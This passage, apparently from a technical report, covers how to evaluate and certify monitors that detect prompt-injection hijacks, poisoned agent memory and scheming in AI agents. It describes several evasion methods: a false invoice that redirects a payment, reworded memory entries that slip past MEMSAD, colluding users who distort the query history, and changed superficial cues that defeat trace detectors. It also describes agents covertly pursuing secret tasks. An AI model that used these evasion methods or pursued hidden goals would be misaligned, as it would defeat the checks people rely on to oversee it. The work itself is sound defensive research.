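Randomised smoothing needs no Lipschitz constant. The monitor makes many copies of a trace, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and records the share p of copies that raise an alarm. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) showed how far p can fall if an attacker first moves the trace by a distance r.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the answer. The noisy copies of the original and of the shifted trace follow two known Gaussian distributions, and the monitor's alarm region has probability p under the first. Among all regions with that probability, the one with the lowest probability under the second comes from a likelihood-ratio test. For two Gaussians of equal spread, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The share of alarms after the shift is therefore at least

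Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If p is 0.99 and both σ and r are 0.5, the bound is Φ(2.33 − 1), or just under 0.91. It falls to 0.63 for a shift of 1, and to 0.5 for a shift of 1.16.

The formula holds for any monitor, but using it takes a lot of computation. To establish with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99, the monitor has to process 299 noisy copies and raise an alarm on every one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, smoothing took 3.8 seconds per image, while their basic detectors took 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. Noise can also greatly reduce accuracy. A smoothing-based detector for VGG16 caught 53% of the attacks of size 0.1 and wrongly rejected 60% of the ordinary images.

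Xiang and colleagues use the same bound to certify their detector for hidden triggers, patterns that make a model choose the attacker's class. The detector inspects a whole model before anyone uses it. It takes one sample from each class, adds noise many times, averages the shares with which the model picks each class, and looks at the largest average. A model without a trigger should pick different classes for different samples. If a trigger changes each sample by at most Δ, and the model picks the attacker's class for at least a share π of the noisy copies that contain the trigger, then it also picks that class for at least

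Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ)

of the noisy copies without it. When this number exceeds the alarm threshold, the detector is certain to flag the model.

The condition favours the defender in a useful way. A trigger that works reliably has a high π and an inconspicuous one has a small Δ, and both make detection easier to guarantee. An attacker who wants to escape the guarantee has to accept a less reliable or a more visible trigger. Xiang and colleagues tested triggers of size up to 0.75 that succeeded more than 90% of the time:

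| Images | Detected in the test | Certified | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

The method does not cover attacks with several triggers or several target classes.

### Why rewriting a text respects no such bound

These certificates are useful against an attacker who has to stay close to an original. Someone who alters a photograph often wants it to look unaltered to a person, so a limit on the size of the change is plausible. The sender of a false invoice can send any message that the agent will obey, and gains nothing by staying close to the attacks in the company's test set.

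Distance is also a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Replacing 0313 with 7752 in an account number changes four characters and sends the money to a thief, while a complete rewording may leave the meaning the same. A builder could certify a monitor against any replacement of up to five words, but that would not cover a rewritten mail, which differs in nearly every word. A bound large enough to include every rewording of an attack would also include legitimate invoices, and the certified monitor would have to flag those too.

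The attacker can only indirectly change the trace that the monitor reads, by editing a mail that the agent then acts on. Changing one word of the mail may lead the agent to call different tools and so cause a large change in the trace. A certificate for small changes to the trace therefore does not clearly establish which edits to the mail it covers.

A builder can still prove a guarantee for a monitor that relies on features no wording can alter. A monitor that flags every payment to an account not on file gives the same result whatever the mail contains, so its guarantee covers all texts. In the earlier example with four kinds of session, this rule detects 70% of the hijacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Rewording can't lower the detection rate, but an attacker can still switch to a goal that doesn't require paying an account not on file.

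### A certificate for poisoned memory

MEMSAD is designed to tie its certificate to what an attack needs to succeed. It protects agents that keep memory between sessions. If an attacker adds a false entry, such as a note that Brandt Paper now uses the account ending in 7752, it can affect every later session that retrieves it. MEMSAD checks each new entry before the agent stores it.

Such an agent usually finds memories by similarity. It retrieves the entries whose embeddings, written E, have the highest cosine similarity to that of the current query (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions). A false entry must therefore be similar to the query it is meant to influence. The simplest version of MEMSAD's score is the highest similarity between an entry c and any query q in a history H of recent queries,

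s(c) = max over q in H of cos(E(c), E(q)).

MEMSAD rejects the entry if s(c) > μ + κσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of legitimate entries and κ is usually 2. Gowda points out that score and retrieval depend on the same similarity, so an attacker who gradually lowers an entry's score also makes it less likely to be retrieved. The deployed version averages the highest similarity with the mean similarity to all recent queries, which helps detect entries aimed at many queries at once.

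For the certificate, let q* be the query that the attacker targets, a the similarity of the false entry to q*, and b the highest similarity of any legitimate reference entry to q*. Gowda's lemma states that MEMSAD is certain to reject the entry if

a − b > κσ + η,

where η is the possible error in the threshold. With 50 calibration entries, η is at most 0.044 with 95% confidence. The lemma also requires that q* be in the history and that it not be an outlier among the recent queries.

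A user who colludes with the attacker can violate the last condition by sending queries that distort the history. The targeted query then becomes an outlier, and the false entry's average similarity can be low. Gowda states that a deployment with such a user loses the guarantee. The version that uses only the highest similarity is meant to restore it, but is weaker at detecting entries aimed at many queries. It also still requires q* to be in the history, which holds only a limited number of recent queries.

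The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that b, the best similarity of a legitimate entry to q*, roughly reaches the alarm threshold, which need not be true. Suppose legitimate scores have a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.06, so the threshold is 0.48, and b is only 0.20. A false entry with a similarity of 0.40 to q* exceeds b by 0.20, more than the required 0.164, so the agent would retrieve it first. Yet its score may be only 0.40, in which case MEMSAD accepts it. An operator would have to check separately that b reaches the threshold for every query that needs protection.

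Gowda's experiment suggests that this matters. When an attacker who knew the calibration reworded the false entries, 80% to 100% of them evaded MEMSAD, depending on the attack, and the agent retrieved them as often as before. For one of the attacks, MINJA, Gowda reports that the reworded entries still met the condition of the lemma, with a gap of 0.13 where 0.08 was enough. If that gap is typical, then according to the lemma MEMSAD should have caught all of these entries, but 80% evaded it.

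Rewording accounts for only part of this evasion. In the main experiment, MEMSAD caught 40% of MINJA's original entries and 20% of those from another attack, InjecMEM. It caught all the entries from a third attack, AgentPoison, when the calibration queries contained that attack's trigger phrase, and none otherwise. Combining MEMSAD with two other checks caught every entry from all three attacks without a false alarm, but the attacks used only five, ten and fifteen entries. Even if the entries were independent, zero misses in fifteen tests would only support an upper bound of 18% on the miss rate, and zero misses in five would only support an upper bound of 45%.

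A detection rate per entry can also overstate protection, since one missed entry can do lasting damage. Gowda simulated 20 agents with a shared memory, and false entries reached all of them as quickly with MEMSAD as without it. A stricter threshold prevented the spread.

### What a robust detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that detecting an attack is closely related to withstanding it, although builders often assume that detection is easier. In the paper, a detector either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust for a clean input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. A detector that rejects everything is not robust, because it also rejects x.

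One can turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at distance ε/2. If the detector accepts an input x̂, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives that input.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search will succeed because x itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any other input the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε of x. The detector is robust at that distance, so the label it gives an input it accepts must be correct. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. He also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε.

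The result can be used to check whether a claim about detection is plausible. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed in 2019 that a detector for CIFAR-10 was robust for 75% of images at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier robust for 75% of images at 1.45, but the best known classifier was robust for only 30%. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier far better than any known. He suspected that most of the claims were wrong, mainly because few of the developers had tested against adaptive attackers. Results with mathematical proofs fitted the theory much better. The best certified detector was robust for 37% of images at a distance of 8/255, and the best certified classifier was robust for 39% at half that distance.

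Even with this reduction, a fast, robust detector could exist without an equally robust practical classifier. The reduction's search step is intractable for a neural network, so the classifier it produces would be far too slow to use. Tramèr doubts that this possibility helps much, because the reduction needs no additional training data, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

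The proof also needs a true metric, because it adds two distances of ε/2 to get at most ε. Tramèr notes that patch size, the usual measure for adversarial patches, is not one. "Rewordings that still work on the agent" do not define a distance either, but the number of changed words does, so an analogous argument applies to an agent and its monitor together. Suppose that whenever an attacker changes at most ten words of a mail, the pair either does what the employee wanted or stops. A slow search over similar mails would then give an agent that does the right thing after any change of up to five words, without ever stopping. A builder who finds that implausible should also doubt the claim for ten words.

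### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A monitor's computing power also limits what it can detect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that inspect a prompt before a language model receives it. It proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models harmful prompts are easy to construct but no efficient prompt filter can distinguish them from harmless ones. It also describes a setting in which filtering the model's output is intractable, and concludes that filters without access to a model's internals cannot make it safe.

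The proof for prompts relies on time-lock puzzles, which nobody can solve in fewer than a known number of consecutive computing steps. It requires that the model can run that many steps and the filter can't. The theorem shows that models with this weakness exist, but it doesn't establish that every deployed model has it or that real attackers exploit it.

The theorem's assumptions matter when choosing a monitor. They hold for a small, fast model that screens incoming mail for a much larger agent, but not for a monitor with as much computing time as the agent. They also don't hold for a probe that reads the agent's activations, because the probe uses the results of the agent's own computation.

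A monitor that reads the trace has another advantage over a prompt filter because it receives the agent's actions. However well an attacker disguises the instruction in the invoice email, the payment call must contain the account number in a form the bank can process. This advantage is smaller when the harmful action is sending text, such as an email containing stolen data, because the attacker can disguise that text too.

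## Testing on attacks, tools and data the monitor has not seen

The guarantees above cover new attacks from the builder's own generator, or changes that stay within a stated bound. For anything else, the builder has to test. It helps to change a little more with each test, because a drop in detection then has fewer possible causes:

| Test | What differs from the training data | Weakness it can expose |
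|---|---|---|
| same distribution | only the individual sessions | overfitting, and too many false alarms when attacks are rare |
| unseen tasks | also what the users ask for | memorised tasks |
| unseen tools | also the tools the agent calls | inputs that training never reached |
| another dataset | also the agents, the attacks and the labelling | shortcuts |
| adaptive attacker | attacks chosen with knowledge of the monitor | whatever the attacker manages to find |

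The threshold should stay the same throughout, since a company can't adjust it to attacks that haven't happened yet.

Few published evaluations cover more than the first few items on this list. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven of them, including those of TrajAD, *Trajectory Guard*, *Agent-Sentry* and Zavrak's monitor. In the test sets that contain both normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies make up between 16% and 86% of the total, and no evaluation varies that share. Only four evaluations report a threshold-independent measure such as AUROC. Six include no test on a second dataset, and the other five include only a partial one, for example with attacks but no legitimate traces. Only Praetor's evaluation used adaptive attackers.

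### The same distribution, with rarer attacks

Abbasi and colleagues then ran the first four tests themselves. They trained five detectors on AgentDrift:

- The behaviour regression uses ten counted features, such as the number of steps and of different tools, but no tool names.
- The combined regression adds how often the agent called each tool.
- The recurrent network reads the sequence of tools along with the ten features.
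- The step-embedding network reads an embedding of each step's text. It copies the design of DriftNet, a detector by the makers of AgentDrift.
- The word model is a regression on the words and word pairs in the whole trace.

For each detector, they chose the threshold that flags 80% of the attacks in the training data. The test sessions came from the same generator, 831 of them attacked and 825 legitimate:

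| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision if 2% of sessions are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| behaviour regression | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| combined regression | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| recurrent network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| step-embedding network | 0.998 | 79.6% | 0.1% | over 90% |
| word model | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 77% |

The combined regression has a precision of 80% on the test set, where half the sessions are attacks. If only 2% of sessions were attacks, the same detector would raise about twelve false alarms for every attack it caught. At the company's prevalence of 0.1%, it would catch 77 hijacks a month and raise some 19,200 false alarms, a precision of 0.4%.

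Precision also depends on which legitimate sessions the test includes. The combined regression flagged 11.8% of the routine sessions but 38.7% of the hard negatives. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 11.7% if all legitimate sessions were routine and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. The 7.6% in the table applies when 27% of legitimate sessions are hard negatives, a share that comes from the benchmark's design and not from any company's traffic.

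The word model flagged none of the 825 legitimate sessions, but with so few sessions its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.4%, or 400 false alarms a month for the company. Its near-perfect score also suggests that vocabulary alone separates attacks from legitimate sessions.

### New tasks and new tools

Splitting the data by task made a large difference for Zavrak's metadata monitor, as described earlier, but almost none on AgentDrift. With 35 unseen tasks, the AUROC of the combined regression rose by 0.023 and that of the recurrent network fell by 0.020, both within the margin of error. Holding out the fictional users didn't measurably lower the scores either, even though a lookup table of users had predicted the class well.

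This is probably because all tasks in an AgentDrift domain share the same tools, unlike those in Zavrak's data. A builder who splits the data only by task may therefore miss a weakness that appears when the company connects a new payment service.

Abbasi and colleagues measure this with tool coverage,

κ = (test calls to tools that occur in the benign training traces) / (all test calls).

A company can calculate κ for its own traffic without labelling anything. To test its effect separately, they kept the AgentDrift test sessions but hid the names of randomly chosen tools, so that the detectors treated those tools as unknown:

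| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False alarms, all known | False alarms, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| behaviour regression | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| combined regression | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| recurrent network with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5% to 7% | 5% to 7% |

Without dropout, the ranking of the first three detectors reverses. The one that was best on familiar tools becomes the worst, and the one that ignores tool names becomes the best. The change is gradual, and the rankings cross between 78% and 48% coverage. At 48%, the combined regression has an AUROC of 0.825, and its tool-name features no longer give it any advantage over the behaviour regression.

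The cause lies in inputs that training never reached. The combined regression computes

g(τ) = w_A·z_A(τ) + w_B·z_B(τ) + b,

where z_A contains the tool counts and z_B the ten behaviour features, both rescaled using the training data. If every tool is new, the tool counts are the same for every session, as explained earlier, so the tool term is a constant. In the experiments described next, it added between 1.65 and 1.90 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of an attack by five to seven. Few training sessions had a tool term that high, but now every session has one, so false alarms increase along with detections.

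The constant doesn't affect the ranking, which now depends only on the weights w_B. But those weights were trained to work with the tool counts, and on their own they rank sessions worse than the weights of a model trained without tool counts.

The recurrent network's untrained token for unknown tools had a larger effect. Legitimate sessions from unfamiliar domains scored on average 6.5 log-odds higher than legitimate training sessions, while test sessions with familiar tools scored 0.5 higher.

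Dropout fixes much of this by adding unknown tools to the training data. For the recurrent network, Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool in the training traces with the unknown token 20% of the time, which did not hurt performance on familiar tools. For the combined regression, they added a copy of the training set with the tool counts blanked out. It then ranked sessions from new domains almost exactly as the behaviour regression does.

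In a harsher test, they trained on four of AgentDrift's five domains and tested on the fifth. This is an extreme case because the domains have no tools in common, so every tool in the test was new. The recurrent network's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.74, compared with at least 0.91 for the same domains when training had included them. With dropout, it was between 0.75 and 0.87. When they ran a similar test on the AgentDojo data, leaving out one application area at a time, the combined regression didn't consistently do worse than the behaviour regression.

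#### Thresholds that move with the domain

Thresholds can fail even when a monitor has no untrained inputs. The step-embedding network converts any tool name into numbers as ordinary text, so it has no token for unknown tools. It ranked sessions from unseen domains well, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. But legitimate sessions from three of the domains scored 5 to 7 log-odds higher than those in training, and the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6%. In the other two domains, the detection rate fell instead, to 62% for email and 35% for banking.

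If the false alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6%, the company would get about 10,600 false alarms a month instead of 100. An operator would quickly notice the extra alarms, but not the fall in detection.

Resetting the threshold on unlabelled traffic helps only partly. The group set new thresholds on 200 unlabelled sessions from each unseen domain to restore the original alarm rate. The combined regression still flagged 22% to 31% of legitimate sessions on average. At 2% prevalence, the recurrent network's detection rate fell to between 12% and 27%, because changing the threshold does not improve how well the network ranks attacks above legitimate sessions.

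### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

The next test changes nearly everything. Abbasi and colleagues trained the detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded AgentDojo runs by five language models. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, and the tool coverage is 7.5%. As a control, they also trained each type of detector within AgentDojo and tested it there on other user tasks:

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC after training within AgentDojo |
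|---|---|---|
| behaviour regression | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| combined regression | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| recurrent network | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| step-embedding network | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| word model | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the transferred detectors was distinguishable from chance. At its old threshold, the combined regression flagged 22.4% of the legitimate sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. Without the control, these results could mean that the traces contained too little information. That may be true for the behaviour regression, which reaches only 0.741 even when trained on the right data, but not for the word model.

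The result also depends on how the tester counts failed attacks. If the 4,987 AgentDojo runs in which the attack failed count as legitimate, the recurrent network's AUROC rises from 0.513 to 0.645, although the network is no better at recognising hijacks. The AUROC rises because the network gives failed attacks lower scores than ordinary runs, and failed attacks now far outnumber ordinary runs in the comparison.

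#### What the word model had learned

Each benchmark contains shortcuts that the other doesn't. In AgentDrift, each class of session is generated from its own template, which affects the wording. The token "2026" occurs in 74% of the benign training sessions and 85% of the failed attacks, but in 5% of the hijacked sessions and none of the hard negatives. But removing all digits or replacing the names changed the word model's AUROC by at most 0.001, so the difference must be spread over many words, and a builder can't fix the data by deleting a few of them.

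The attacks in AgentDojo reuse a few fixed phrases. At least one of five such phrases appears in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and 94.7% of the failed attacks, and none appears in runs without an attack. A rule that only looks for these five phrases would separate hijacked from benign runs with an AUROC of 0.998, slightly better than the word model. A detector can therefore score high on this benchmark without having learned anything about what the agent did.

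The detectors that don't read any text also depended on a shortcut. Much of their signal came from one superficial cue that the attacker controls. When the group changed that cue in the attacked AgentDrift sessions and left everything else alone, detection rates fell sharply:

| Detector | Original attacks | Same attacks with the cue changed |
|---|---|---|
| combined regression | 77.1% | 3.3% |
| recurrent network | 68.2% | 0% |
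| step-embedding network | 79.6% | 53.1% |

The group didn't test whether the changed attacks would still hijack an agent. But the change is unrelated to the attacker's goal, so there is little reason to assume the attacks would fail.

### A monitor trained on neither dataset

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source protection system for agents. AlignmentCheck is a prompt for a general language model. After each tool call, the model receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and checks whether the latest action serves a goal other than the user's. AlignmentCheck flags the whole session if it flags any step. The model doesn't receive what the tools returned, so neither the attacker's text nor the benchmark's fixed phrases can influence it directly.

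AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either dataset, worked where the trained detectors had failed. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial one. It was also better at distinguishing successful hijacks from failed ones. With Llama, it flagged 21% of the failed attacks, and with Claude 6%, compared with 31% for the word model trained within AgentDojo.

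However, its alarms would still be mostly false:

| Model and dataset | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

With the rates from the first row, the company would catch 90 hijacks a month and get about 17,300 false alarms. With Claude, the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the dataset, so a company couldn't have predicted the AgentDrift result from the AgentDojo one. The 32% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 20% to 59%, because it is based on only about 15 false alarms among 392 legitimate runs.

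In the invoice example, AlignmentCheck would receive the request to pay the invoice, followed by a payment of €1,840 to an account ending in 7752. The account on file, which ends in 0313, appears only in the payee search results, which AlignmentCheck doesn't receive. It would therefore have no evidence that the payment is going to the wrong account.

Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested transfer between only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction. The two benchmarks differ in tools, agents, attacks and labels, so the experiment can't show which difference made transfer fail. They tested simple detectors of their own and a copy of one published design, not the eleven audited systems. Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, so AlignmentCheck's result there may be too favourable. A Llama model generated AgentDrift, which may have helped the Llama version of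 the monitor on that dataset. They fixed their full analysis plan in advance only for AlignmentCheck. Most of the other analyses repeated earlier ones whose approximate results they already knew.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A single pair of benchmarks could be unrepresentative. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses 18 datasets with 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets include harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions planted in emails and tool outputs, and ordinary text. The paper's classifiers are linear probes that judge prompts rather than complete traces.

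In the usual cross-validation, each test fold contains texts from the same datasets as the training folds. Fomin instead held out one dataset, trained on the others, tested on the held-out one, and repeated this for every dataset (with two similar ones merged). The AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 for the probe on Llama-3.1-8B, and from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920 for three other models. Some of the decline may come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, because a probe whose scores are all slightly too high lowers the pooled AUROC even if it ranks its own test texts correctly.

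One of the datasets consists of real, legitimate business emails from the energy company Enron. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the test emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. A company that buys a monitor for its mail is in the second situation, since its own mail won't have been in the training data.

Detection was just as unpredictable. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks planted in tool outputs, without having trained on it, while the probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

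Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless texts, so a probe can predict the label by identifying the dataset. A second classifier identified the source dataset from the activations with 89% accuracy, or 96.6% after a sparse autoencoder had split the activations into many separate features. But single-class datasets can't fully explain the accuracy gap, which was still 12.5 percentage points on five datasets with a real mixture of both classes.

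Fomin measured how strongly the probe relied on individual datasets. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j when the probe trains on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is missing. The retention

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

is close to 1 if the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is absent. If a feature has a weight of 2 with all the data but 0.1 without one particular dataset, its retention is 0.05, and nearly all its apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this definition, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends on the cutoff, and ranges from 14% to 56% for cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7.

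Removing the 14 shortcuts found for Llama changed the AUROC by only 0.001, apparently because other features took over their role. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including rebalancing the datasets, training against a classifier that predicts the dataset, and deleting the directions in the activations that best reveal it. The overall effect on unseen datasets ranged from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7. Deleting the directions was the worst of the seven, improving detection on one dataset by 21 points but reducing it on another by 34. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so removing the first damages the second. He didn't search exhaustively for the best settings, so better results may be possible.

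Prompted monitors avoid this training problem, but their accuracy depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four prompts for the same task. Detection of planted instructions ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 18.9%. Testing one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how well another will work, even with the same model.

### From synthetic to natural data

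Despite the failures described so far, some monitors trained on generated data do work on real data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write short texts about high-stakes and low-stakes situations, and trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to tell them apart. They removed examples that a simple model could classify from individual words such as "trivial". They tested the probes on six other datasets, five of which contained natural text, including medical records and conversations with chatbots. The best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the datasets used for development.

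At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. The test was also somewhat easier than real traffic, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the group discarded cases that GPT-4o classified as ambiguous. Adding as few as 32 examples from the intended setting noticeably improved the probes.

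High stakes may be an unusually easy target, since medicine and large sums of money look much the same in any dataset. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared it with two other targets. Four language models each wrote 600 training conversations per target, once from a general description and once from a detailed one that listed the kinds of conversation in the test data. With 590 training examples, the mean AUROCs on fourteen test sets from other sources were:

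| What the probe detects | General description | Detailed description | Trained on the test sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| a high-stakes situation | 0.84 to 0.90 | 0.93 to 0.95 | 0.98 |
| a reply that could harm somebody | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.86 to 0.91 | at least 0.98 |
| a reply that follows the user's instruction | 0.67 to 0.79 | 0.71 to 0.93 | 0.98 |

The last column shows that all three targets can be learned, so the gaps come from the synthetic data. The third target is the closest to detecting a hijack (where the agent stops doing what the user asked), and it transferred worst. Even for the high-stakes target, the score was lowest on the only test set made of tool-calling traces, averaging 0.82 compared with at least 0.96 on the other three.

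Checkervarty attributes the difference to how well one kind of example covers the others. A probe trained on a single kind of generated high-stakes conversation reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the other generated kinds. For instruction-following, the AUROC was 0.80 on the other generated kinds and 0.59 on real examples. A model can disobey an instruction in many unrelated ways, such as refusing without a reason or contradicting a document, so training a probe on one does little to help it detect the others.

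The company can run the same check before it has any real attacks, by training the monitor on payment fraud alone and testing it on mail theft. If the monitor does poorly, the company should expect it to miss the kinds of attack that the generator leaves out.

Checkervarty developed these probes with some information about the test sources, using real examples from those sources to decide when to stop training and writing the detailed descriptions with knowledge of how the test sets were built.

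*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* found that probes trained on synthetic data predicted a language model's decisions in 35 real test cases. However, the probes carried no information about the model's eventual choice before it began to reason, because they transferred only to the way a decision takes shape during reasoning.

The best example for complete agent traces is *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*. Scheming here means an agent covertly pursuing a goal of its own, without having been hijacked by an outsider. The monitors are large language models that read the agent's actions and give a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The paper used 2,000 synthetic traces to choose among 15 prompts and three models, then tested the selected monitors on 7,500 traces of agents working in real software environments.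 Programs checked whether each agent had carried out its secret task.

The group averaged each monitor's detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0% to 20%. Random guessing would score 0.1 and a perfect monitor would score 1. The monitors chosen with the two synthetic datasets scored 0.853 and 0.866. A monitor chosen with 1,000 traces from the test environments scored 0.81, so the synthetic data was no worse for choosing a monitor than data from the test environments.

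Using the synthetic traces more intensively mostly didn't help. When the group refined the best prompts, by hand or automatically, results on the real environments usually stayed the same or got worse, because the prompts began to fit peculiarities of the generated traces. Fine-tuning an open model on all 2,000 traces worked no better than choosing a good prompt for it. The test was probably easier than deployment in one respect, because the group excluded the 49% of runs in which the agent received a secret task but failed at it, and these may be the hardest to classify.

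This result fits with AlignmentCheck's. In both cases, a general language model answers a written question, and synthetic data at most helps to choose the wording. A detector trained only on generated traces has much more opportunity to learn how the generator writes. The comparison doesn't prove that this is the reason, because the language models are also vastly larger than the detectors trained on AgentDrift.

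### Attackers who adapt

In all these tests, the attacks were fixed before the monitor was run on them. Fomin reports that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. He also warns that good results on unseen datasets do not show how a monitor would perform against adaptive attackers, because a monitor can generalise well to existing attacks and still have weaknesses that an attacker can search for.

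The strength of a claim that a monitor withstood an adaptive attacker depends on what the attacker knew. The weakest attacker knows only that there is a monitor. A stronger one can submit attacks and find out which raised an alarm, and the strongest has the monitor's weights, training data and threshold. The sender of the Brandt Paper mail would learn little from his attack beyond whether the money arrived. But he could download AlignmentCheck's published prompt and practise on a copy, so tests of a public monitor should assume the strongest attacker.

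The attacker's budget matters as much. Suppose a monitor has a 90% chance of detecting each attempt, independently of the others. An attacker with one attempt has a 10% chance of getting through, while an attacker with 20 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of getting through at least once. If the company blocks a sender after the first alarm, the extra attempts hardly help unless the attacker has many addresses. A test report should therefore state how many attempts the attacker had, how much computing time or human work went into them, and what happened after an alarm.

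The tester has to check that attacks still work after they are disguised to evade the monitor. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts hijack the agent and the monitor detects 80% of those, leaving 12 undetected hijacks. The attacker then disguises the attacks. Now only 10 of 100 succeed, and the monitor detects 20% of those, leaving 8. The company is slightly safer even though the detection rate is much lower. The tester therefore needs to measure the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal without an alarm, because the detection rate alone can make the monitor look better or worse than it is.

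Testers should leave the monitor's threshold unchanged during the test and report the false-alarm rate at that threshold. Otherwise, a builder could make the monitor appear to withstand any attack by having it flag nearly everything.

Failed attempts by an adaptive attacker are also weaker evidence than detected random attacks. The 1% limit on the miss rate holds after 300 detected synthetic attacks but not after 300 failed adaptive attempts, because those aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution. They show only that this attacker, with this method and budget, didn't find a way past the monitor.

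### A checklist

Abbasi and colleagues end with seven recommendations for evaluating trace detectors. The following list combines them with Fomin's method and the requirements for adaptive tests:

1. Fix the threshold before using any test data. Report the detection rate for each kind of attack, and the false-alarm rate for routine sessions and hard negatives separately.
2. Give the precision at several stated prevalences, including the lowest one that is realistic for the operator, and describe the mix of legitimate sessions behind it.
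3. Run a simple word model and a search for fixed phrases on the same data. If they do as well as the monitor, the dataset can't show that the monitor recognises hijacks.
4. Keep the tasks in the training and test data separate.
5. Report the tool coverage of every test set, and include one in which at least half the calls go to new tools. If the monitor uses tool names as inputs, train it with dropout.
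6. Test on data from another source, and train the same type of monitor within that source as a control. With several datasets, leave out each in turn and publish the individual results as well as the average.
7. State whether failed attacks count as attacks, as legitimate sessions or as neither.
8. Change the superficial cues that an attacker controls, and check that the changed attacks still hijack the agent.
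9. Put prompted and purchased monitors through the same tests, with the exact prompt, model and decision rule that the operator will use.
10. Let somebody attack the finished monitor, and disclose what the attacker knew, how many attempts and how much work the attack took, and how many attempts achieved their goal without an alarm.
11. Before relying on the alarms, measure the false-alarm rate on the operator's own recent sessions.

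## Running, auditing and retraining the monitor

Once the monitor runs on live sessions, an analyst reads every session that triggers an alarm and decides whether it was an attack, so the company learns whether each alarm was correct. But it doesn't find out about a missed hijack until a supplier complains about an unpaid invoice, and it may never discover the theft of a mail folder. Similarly, the figures that organisations have published from their own use cover alarms fairly well but misses hardly at all.

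### Figures from deployed monitors

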